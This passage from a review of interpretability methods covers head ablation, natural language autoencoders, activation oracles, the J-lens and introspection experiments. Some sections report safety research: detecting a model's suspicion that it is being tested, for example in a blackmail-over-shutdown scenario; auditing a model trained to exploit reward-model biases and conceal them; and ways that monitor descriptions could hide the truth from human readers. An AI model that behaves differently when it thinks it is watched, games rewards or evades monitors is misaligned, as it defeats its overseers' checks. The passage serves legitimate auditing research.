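| Programming | 200 | 16.0 | 17.0 | 20.0 |
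| Swearing | 200 | 85.4 | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 100 | 34.5 | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Average accuracy on four general tests fell by less than 3 points in each case. Removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by only about 6 points. The heads selected on one set of mathematics problems also mattered on another set.

The 100 runs don't include the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting by trying every combination of three run counts and three group sizes, which takes 1,800 runs, more than testing each head once. The method saves runs only if the settings are already known, and the best settings varied between models and abilities.

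Several premises of the recovery argument hold here by construction. The researchers know the complete list of heads, so they don't have to learn a dictionary. They choose the measurement matrix themselves, and every head is off in some runs, so no column is zero. They can also check the answer by switching off the selected heads and testing the model again, which someone who has only a summary cannot do.

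The method also assumes that the effects of different heads add up. This cannot be true of the heads that the model needs for almost everything. Removing either of two such heads lowered the mathematics score from 78.5% to about 1%, so removing both cannot lower it twice as far. Bair and colleagues filtered out these "universal" heads. For the rest, a method that also models interactions between heads did about as well with 500 runs as theirs did with 300, although it searched only 96 heads.

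Whether the other assumption, sparsity, holds depends on the ability. For mathematics, two heads account for most of the effect, and earlier research had linked both to arithmetic. For hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, no method found a small group of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal caused a large drop in performance.

Even in mathematics, the method recovers the overall effect better than the exact list of important heads. With 100 runs, it found on average only half of the top two heads and a third of the top five, as ranked by testing each head separately. With 300 runs, these shares rose to 67% and 53%. Heads with small effects are hard to find because the other 20 or so heads in a group also change the accuracy.

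The five heads are necessary for the ability but not sufficient, since the model did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and removed most of the others. The recovered list also describes an average over 100 problems. It shows where the model does some of its arithmetic, but not which numbers it is adding at a given moment.

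## Text descriptions of activations and how to check them

A probe tests for something its user has already chosen to look for. A user who does not yet know what to look for needs a description of the whole activation, such as the paragraphs a natural language autoencoder (NLA) generates. Of the methods for reading language models, NLAs, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, are most like a learned measurement matrix with a neural decoder. The verbalizer, which generates the text, corresponds to the matrix, and the reconstructor corresponds to the decoder.

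### How the two parts learn

Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one word, and it writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from, reads this text and outputs a list of numbers. If t is the text and R(t) the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of

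‖h − R(t)‖₂²

over many activations h and over the verbalizer's random choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, so the text does not have to convey its length.

Without preparation, the copies write nonsense because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages cut off at random points and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. The verbalizer was trained to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the passages, so its summaries are guesses about the model's state, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

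Reinforcement learning follows. In the unrolled autoencoder of Wu and colleagues, gradients pass from the decoder back to the measurement matrix, but here the sampled words block them. Each training step therefore works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description. The smaller the error, the higher the reward.
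3. The verbalizer's weights change so that descriptions with high rewards become more likely. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its starting point.
4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary gradient step to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − R(t)‖₂²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖₂²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Training on the summaries usually gives 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount.

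None of the recovery guarantees covers this system. The verbalizer is nonlinear and its output is random, so there is no matrix whose columns anyone could examine. Both parts also begin as copies of the model, so they share its knowledge. Given the words "Joseon dynasty", the reconstructor can fill in much of what the model associates with Korean history, even if the text states none of it. The reconstructor therefore resembles the generator of Bora and colleagues, with a text as its input. It can produce only activations that some short text evokes, so its error is at least the distance from h to the nearest of them.

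An auditor needs to understand the text, but training measures only how well the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

### What the reconstruction score measures

A high score means the text, combined with what the reconstructor has learned, narrows down what the activation could be. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

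A description can also omit what matters most. Suppose the total variance of the activations is 1, and one direction encodes whether the model thinks it is being tested. The component along this direction is 0.1 if it does and −0.1 if it does not, and both cases are equally common, so the component has a variance of 0.01. A description that conveys everything else perfectly but never mentions testing therefore scores 0.99. If a later layer amplifies the component and its sign determines whether the model deletes a file, this description omits the fact that decides the outcome. A real description that scores 0.8 leaves twenty times as much variance unexplained. If the model suspects a test in only one case out of a hundred, omitting the component lowers the score by only about 0.0004.

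*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, in NLAs trained on the model Qwen3-8B. In one test, Qwen answered mathematics problems without written reasoning, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible technique. Another test checked whether the description indicated when a book was written. Scores on both tests rose during the first 100 training steps and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces some useful information with details that help reconstruction more.

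The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. If a trained NLA's verbalizer swapped the words "French" and "German", and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction would be unchanged, but a human reader would be wrong about the language every time. Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the same holds for every one-to-one rewriting of the texts. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore cannot guarantee that a person will learn the truth from the descriptions.

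The initial summaries and the penalty keep the text readable. In early runs without the summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text even as the score rose. With the summaries, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but weak evidence that the descriptions are true, because paraphrasing a false statement preserves its meaning. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

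Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and eight false ones that changed one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". A second model tried to pick out the true account, and was scored on a scale where 0% is its result with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. It scored 92 to 100% when given the conversation itself, but when given the NLA's description instead, it scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. Matching a description to its conversation was much easier, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen.

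An NLA is unnecessary for facts that are already clear from the conversation, so Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions revealed that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which could be checked by running the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLAs did not improve on a similar question after the first 100 steps, and they suspect that activations contain little about what a model would have done under other circumstances. But Denamganaï's probe suggests that, at least in the two models tested, much of the loss occurs when the activation is turned into text.

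### False details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation, in which the verbalizer presents false statements as fact, by applying an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary texts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked them against the text. Claims about the theme, such as "historical records of the Joseon dynasty", were correct more often than claims about names and, especially, alleged quotations. False claims were usually still related to the subject. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a specific Korean chronicle that the text did not mention.

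The researchers also looked for signs that could help a reader spot false claims:

- They compared the descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true.
- They deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average, but the results varied so much that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any one claim.

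However, repeating a claim across tokens does not independently confirm it, because neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all. If the verbalizer associates a certain king with a certain dynasty, it may name that king at every token of a text about the dynasty, just as all the samples from a generative model can share an error that comes from the model's prior.

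The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing reduced it by rewarding claims that a judge could confirm and penalizing those it could refute. This worked well as a final phase of 50 steps, but the descriptions became vague when they did it throughout training. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's description placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the description from the NLA supervised throughout training mentioned only a "likely university setting". The judge also ignored claims about the model's inner state, because it had no way to check them. Auditors care most about those claims, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' study does not cover them either.

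A summary that names the wrong king resembles a medical image with a false detail, where the prior fills in what the readings leave open. But an image decoder adds the detail after the measurement, whereas the verbalizer has access to the entire activation and puts the false detail into the summary itself. Also, a null-space error leaves the readings unchanged, while deleting a false claim from the summary changes the reconstruction, and changes it more if the claim is related to the text. Naming the wrong king may move the reconstruction towards the right dynasty, so training could partly reward the error.

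### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognizes them and behaves better than usual. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

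Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions change when that belief should change. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50 descriptions. Two researchers checked 186 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 97%. The study made three comparisons:

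1. **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of these 10, the model never expressed any suspicion in writing. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the share was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.
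2. **Steering.** The researchers computed the difference between activations for a prompt that announces a test and for a similar prompt that does not. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the share of aware transcripts in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share.
3. **More realistic prompts.** In all eleven evaluations that Claude rewrote to look more like real requests, the share fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise.

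These results support using NLAs to compare one test with another, but not to estimate how often a model suspects a test. It is arbitrary to count a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions is flagged. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The method also missed cases in the blackmail test, where it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response with thousands. The descriptions did not mention a written suspicion even right next to it.

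For SWE-bench, the grader counted a description even if it only identified the benchmark's format. The verbalizer might have learned this format in its own training and add the benchmark's name to any description of a similar programming task. The steering test is harder to explain this way, because it changes the activations directly. But it shows only that changing the activations along this direction changes the descriptions, not that the model believes it is being tested whenever a description mentions a test.

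### Searching for a hidden motive

In a second test, an automated investigator based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why a model behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. The investigator succeeded if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

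Without the training data, the investigator won in 12 to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, it got the model to suggest chocolate, applied the NLA to the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

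At a success rate of 12%, twenty independent runs would have a 92% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to recognize the correct report. The NLA did not help when the investigator could search the pretraining data alone, because a simple search for "reward model" soon led to the invented study. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours found. The choice of layer mattered too, as NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but not reward models.

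The verbalizer started as a copy of the manipulated model, so its weights contained traces of the Oxford study, even though its later training data did not mention the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that NLA training brings out the model's latent knowledge. Whether this knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights hardly matters for an audit, but it matters a lot for judging the NLA as a measurement, because a description based on the weights would be the same whatever the activation contained.

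### Readers that answer questions

Other methods train a model to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. *LatentQA* introduced this task and a way to generate the training data. One model receives an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and a second model learns to answer questions about the resulting activations. An activation oracle is the same kind of model as the second, but its training also includes yes-or-no questions and predicting the words before or after an activation.

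Such a reader is more flexible than a probe, because the user can ask a new question without training anything. But the question suggests an answer. If a reader is asked whether the model considers the user Russian, it can guess from the wording, while an NLA that mentions Russian unprompted had no such cue. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted scores by up to 10%. One oracle, when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. In Denamganaï's test with true and false accounts, an oracle's answer to one general request gave a score of 19%, so this type of reader did not close the gap either.

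Huang and co-authors pass the activation through a learned, sparse list of concepts before a model answers the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as a way to tie answers to the mechanism. As with a sparse reconstruction, the user can see which concepts the answering model received. But if the list lacks a concept, no answer can draw on that part of the activation. The answering model can also still add information of its own to the concepts it receives.

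### The activation or the describer's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests where such answers come from. It examines both LIT, the method behind LatentQA, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model that has had no additional training.

They first gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and a question, such as one about a country's currency, but no activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same share as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as LIT's on most tasks. Success on these questions may therefore show only that the activations reveal the input text and that the describer knows the answer.

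To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the describer, on biographies of invented people. In one version, nationality and tastes matched what the names suggest. In another, they shuffled these attributes among the people, and in a third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

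| Biographies | Question only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Names and attributes made up | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Patchscopes had an advantage because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of its many outputs. Even so, neither method revealed anything about the made-up people. With activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the describer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. In the reverse test, only the describer had learned about the made-up people, and LIT still gave the "right" answers 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

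These results show how easily a describer's knowledge can be mistaken for the target's, but they do not prove that the describers overlooked available information. After Li and colleagues also trained the describer on similar biographies, linear probes on the target's activations did about as well as LIT, at only 18 to 38%, so the activations may have contained little information about the attributes. The study also did not cover NLAs.

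There is some evidence that NLA descriptions draw on the activation. Researchers have trained models to keep a word secret and give only hints about it. The original model's NLA has no information about the secret word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), an NLA described the difference between such a model's activations and the original model's, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. Bazzani and Mossing also recovered secret words from the activation at the start of the model's reply, before it had given any hint.

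They also found that, for almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B judged an author's age group or native language more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions included information that Qwen represented but could not readily report. The text also contained this information, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 inferred native language and historical period much more accurately from the text alone.

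### Cost and use in monitoring

A probe computes one weighted sum per activation, while an NLA generates hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anyone monitoring long transcripts must therefore choose which activations to describe, and can miss information that appears only in the others.

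Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of tokens and described the average. Averaging is a linear measurement that preserves what the activations have in common and dilutes what only one of them contains. Longer windows made it harder to recover secret words, which the descriptions mention mostly at the start of a reply. But when Qwen had made up information that a broken tool could not provide, signs of the fabrication became more frequent as the window grew, until it extended beyond the made-up passage. The best window length therefore depends on what the monitor has to detect, which brings back part of the problem that a general description was meant to avoid.

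In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. NLAs could help with both, but when Anthropic introduced them, it called them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. Its researchers also try to confirm an NLA's descriptions by independent methods before fully trusting them.

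## The part of its own state that a model can report

A model can also report some of its own state when someone asks. If a user tells Claude to think of a sport and then name it, the answer depends on something already in the activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for the part of an activation that a model can report in this way.

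### How the J-lens works

The J-lens measures how a small change in an activation affects what the model is likely to say. A change in the activation h passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at the same position and at all later ones. For small changes this effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over token positions and a thousand prompts:

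J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Each layer has its own J, with d rows and d columns. The model's usual output step then turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh)).

Here U is the model's output matrix, with one row per token. The function "norm" rescales its input, and "softmax" turns the tokens' scores into probabilities. Each row of UJ contains d weights and is called the J-lens vector of the corresponding token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score depends only on the product of its vector with h. The score is therefore a linear reading of h, like a probe's, but its weights come from the model's causal structure instead of labelled examples.

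The averaging matters because the derivatives for a single prompt also reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt. Over many prompts, these particular uses average out, leaving a general tendency to say the word.

An older method, the tuned lens, instead trains a linear map to predict the model's final output from an earlier activation. For one question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red" at successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" almost from the start. Of the methods compared, the J-lens was the best at finding known intermediate steps, though it was the worst at predicting the next token. A decoder trained to predict the answer tends to output it even at layers where the model is still computing it.

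In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the word lists from the J-lens are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they simply show the next token. The results below come mainly from the layers in between.

### From scores to a sparse list

A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has numbers, so many combinations of J-lens vectors add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only combinations of a few vectors, typically at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is the set of all such combinations, and the J-space part of an activation is the point in this set closest to it. They find it approximately with gradient pursuit, a greedy sparse-recovery algorithm:

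1. Find the J-lens vector that best matches the part of h that the current list leaves unexplained.
2. Add this vector to the list and adjust the weights to fit h better.
3. Subtract the weighted sum from h, and repeat until the list is full.

The greedy algorithm can give a different list from taking the highest scores. Suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0), "dogs" has (0.96, −0.28) and "tax" has (0, 1), and the activation is (2, 1). The scores are 2 for "dog", 1.64 for "dogs" and 1 for "tax", so the top two words are "dog" and "dogs". The greedy algorithm also picks "dog" first. This leaves (0, 1) unexplained, so it picks "tax" second, and the two words together explain the activation completely.

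The recovery guarantees do not cover this step. Vectors for related words can be nearly parallel, as in the example, which gives the matrix a poor restricted isometry constant. The rest of the activation also acts as a large measurement error. If the J-space part accounts for 10% of the variance, the remainder is about three times as long. The bound of Candes, Romberg and Tao, with its constant of 12, would then allow a recovery error about 36 times the size of the J-space part. Evidence for the J-space therefore has to come from experiments that change it and measure the effect on the model's behavior.

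*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains replies from outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work. In one, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", which contains whatever the model can access. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", while the W-space might have a single representation of a dog, and perhaps another for a sheepdog. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, likewise calls the J-lens a useful approximation. A model that splits numbers into digits may still represent twenty-two as one concept, but the J-lens has no vector for it.

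### Which part of a concept controls the report

In the basic experiment, the researchers swapped one concept for another. They told Claude to think of a sport, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Claude then answered "Rugby".

This alone doesn't show that the J-space is special, because other directions that encode the same concept might work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before Claude answered a prompt of the form "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a J-space part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. They scaled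 the changes to the same size and swapped each part separately.

They ran a similar test with questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. The table gives the success rates for both experiments. In the naming test, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the two-step test, the new answer had to be the most likely output.

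| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control, because changing the remainder could cause later layers to work out the new concept and write it into the J-space. The researchers prevented this by clamping the relevant J-space values, or holding them at what they were without the swap. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, so the remainder had mainly acted through the J-space.

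Making the two parts equally large magnifies the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder, because a part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. The experiment therefore shows that J-space directions have more effect at equal strength, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its natural size. Some effect on naming is also expected, because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on the model's words. The two-step questions are better evidence, since the model never says "spider".

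Nanda and two collaborators tried to reproduce the findings on a smaller open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In the external commentary, Nanda reports that swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. The main pattern therefore has some support outside Claude, but the exact percentages may not hold for other models.

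### How much fits into the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues counted the active J-lens vectors by adding them one at a time until another vector improved the reconstruction less than random directions did. The median count was about 25. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In another test, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked at each comma which of the words were among the top 25 in the J-lens at any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared across these layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, almost all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. When the list switched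 from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

Finding "whale" in the list therefore doesn't show that the text mentions a whale, because the word may only be part of how the model represents "animals". *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) suggests that the token-based method inflates the count of 25, and that the contents may be closer to a single state of mind than to dozens of separate items. Butlin and co-authors point out that the method also undercounts, because it leaves out any accessible concept without its own token.

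The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the experiments, compare the J-space with the "global workspace" that they believe makes information available throughout the human brain. They also write that, by the logic of compressed sensing, sparse concepts can share dimensions without interference. That claim is too strong for the simple weighted sums that a model's layers compute, because overlapping directions interfere in those sums.

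The limit also depends on the task. When Claude had to keep two kinds of things in mind while copying a sentence, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token. When one was an arithmetic problem, the two rarely appeared together. At tokens where one task was present, the other was present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. Someone looking at a single token could therefore miss one of the tasks.

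### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the test would affect reasoning more than speech. Even the strongest removal hardly changed scores on multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, recognizing sentiment or judging grammar. Scores on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 with its J-space intact. Scores on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

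A test with Spanish passages shows the same division within a single piece of knowledge. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question. The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

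The model therefore used information about the language that the swap did not affect. Someone reading the J-space list would have correctly predicted what the model would report, but would have been wrong about what it would write next.

### Whether 93% of the state is lost

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as accounting for "less than a tenth of the overall activity". That figure concerns whole activations, whereas the median of 6 to 7% concerns the vector for a single concept. Together, they don't imply that a model cannot report about 93% of what it knows.

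Variance is also a poor measure of information, as the NLA scores showed. The larger part may only repeat what the smaller part contains. Suppose an activation encodes whether the sport is soccer or rugby in two numbers that always have the same sign. One is 10 or −10, and the other is 1 or −1. The second number has only 1% of the variance, but if there is little noise, it reveals the sport as reliably as the first. A concept's remainder may likewise partly copy what its J-space part reveals. The clamping experiment fits this, because later layers could sometimes recover the concept from the remainder.

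Much of what lies outside the J-space is also low-level. Gurnee and colleagues ran the directions of sparse autoencoder features through the J-lens and checked whether the scores peaked at a few tokens. Excluding features that merely trigger the next word, at most about 15% at any layer had such peaks. Those without peaks included features for the loop variable in a piece of code, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers, which few auditors would need to know about.

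Besides bookkeeping, the part of the state outside the J-space can hold a more accurate record of the text than the part that the model reports. In one experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens ranking, but a probe for the programming language, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved. Real Python code did move this probe. In another case, a sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic through practice and bypass the J-space.

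### The loss from keeping only the top words

The full set of J-lens scores loses much less information about the activation h than the word list does. In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors spread across most of the activation's dimensions, and together they typically span all of them. When they do, the matrix UJ has no null space apart from the zero vector, so a reader with the unscaled score for every token, to unlimited precision, could solve for h exactly. Rescaling removes the activation's overall length, and limited precision would blur directions that barely affect the scores, but the direction of h would largely survive.

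A reader normally sees only the top of the ranking. The number of possible lists limits how much they can convey. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of ways to choose 25 of them is

100,000! / (25! · 99,975!) ≈ 2³³².

A list without scores or a meaningful order can therefore carry at most about 332 bits. If the order counts, the limit is about 415 bits. An activation of 5,376 numbers stored with 16 bits each takes up 86,016 bits, although many of those bits are noise or redundant.

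A fairer comparison counts the possible sets of active features. There are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 active features out of a million. If all these choices were possible, a list of 25 words could not distinguish between most of them, however powerful the decoder. Its 332 bits could identify at most 19 active features, even if the list used its capacity perfectly. Real lists carry less, because words such as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" tend to appear together. Six independent words would carry only about 90 bits.

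The full set of scores mixes features, but the word list selects among them by keeping only the top 25 words. A feature that slightly raises thousands of scores affects the measurement but may never bring a word into the list. Someone who reads only the list would then miss the feature, just as if its column in the measurement matrix were all zeros. The third premise of the recovery argument, that the summary keeps a trace of every feature, could therefore hold for the scores but fail for the list.

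Which words appear in the list also depends on the model's task. Claude tracks the length of a line of text so that it can break the next one at about the right place. While it was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing the J-space values for the count did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at many tokens, and the same change altered the answer. A word may therefore be missing because the model is using a property but does not currently need to talk about it.

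The J-lens is more open-ended than a set of 25 probes, but its vocabulary still limits what it can show. "Blackmail" consists of more than one token, so the J-lens shows only "black". Reading and swapping the intermediate concept in two-step questions both worked much less often when that concept had several tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two ways around this limit. One, the "template lens", has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, computed from passages in which that word would come next. Replacing the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven can change the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. This did not work with the J-lens vectors for the first token of each name. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

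The "oracle lens" generates short phrases and is closer to an NLA. One model proposes phrases, a second turns each into a direction, and a weighted sum of these directions has to approximate the activation. The second model stays fixed while the first one learns, so the two cannot develop a private code. This should reduce invented details, but it lowers accuracy. The phrases explained only 31% of the variance, measured after a rescaling that evens out the activation's directions.

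The difference from NLAs matters in audits. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude unexpectedly replied in Russian. An NLA's descriptions indicated that Claude had taken the user for a Russian speaker from the beginning, while the J-lens lists contained nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". The researchers treated the NLA's account as correct, so they scored this as a failure of the J-lens. But the signal may have been too weak to appear in the lists, or the NLA may have supplied a plausible explanation of its own, and the comparison does not show which.

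### Asking the model itself

So far, researchers have read the J-space and compared it with the model's answers. Introspection experiments instead test whether a model can notice and describe changes in its own state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the vector for a concept to a model's activations, told the model that this might happen, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

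Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated this experiment with large open models in 2026 and found that detecting a change and naming it are separate abilities. The models could sometimes tell that something was unusual but not identify the concept, and then tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". This resembles the difference between detecting a signal and recovering it. Reporting whether anything has changed takes one bit, while identifying the right concept out of a thousand takes about ten.

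Gurnee and colleagues came across a similar guess. Without injecting anything, they started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was also near the top of the J-lens while the model was reading the question. The report therefore reflected the model's state but was wrong about where the thought came from.

When they injected a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the question, the model named the injected concept in most trials, and only at the point where the answer called for it. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at copying J-space content between tokens lowered the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it. These results are better than Lindsey's, but the J-lens had already linked the injected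 directions to words, so the results do not show that a model can report an arbitrary change.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An and colleagues, 2025) tests which activation directions a model can report. The researchers labeled each example sentence according to the model's activation along a chosen direction. After seeing several examples, the model had to predict the label for a new sentence. It did better for directions that had a clear meaning or explained more of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the reportable space has far fewer dimensions than the activations. But if a direction encodes something like the mood of a sentence, a model could learn the labels from the sentences alone, so correct predictions would not show that it monitored its own activations.

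A model's explanations of how it reached an answer can be less reliable than its reports of single concepts. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier work by Anthropic in which a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little resemblance to its internal process. People make similar mistakes about their own reasoning. The J-space can contain the intermediate results of a calculation without a description of the circuits that produced them.

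The model may also leave out something in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of outcomes, then started its answer with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" appeared prominently in the J-lens. In 88% of cases, Claude still argued for the option it had been given, and someone reading only the answer would have seen no sign of a conflict. It is therefore useful to distinguish what a model represents, what it could report and what it says.

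### Training that changes the state and its summary

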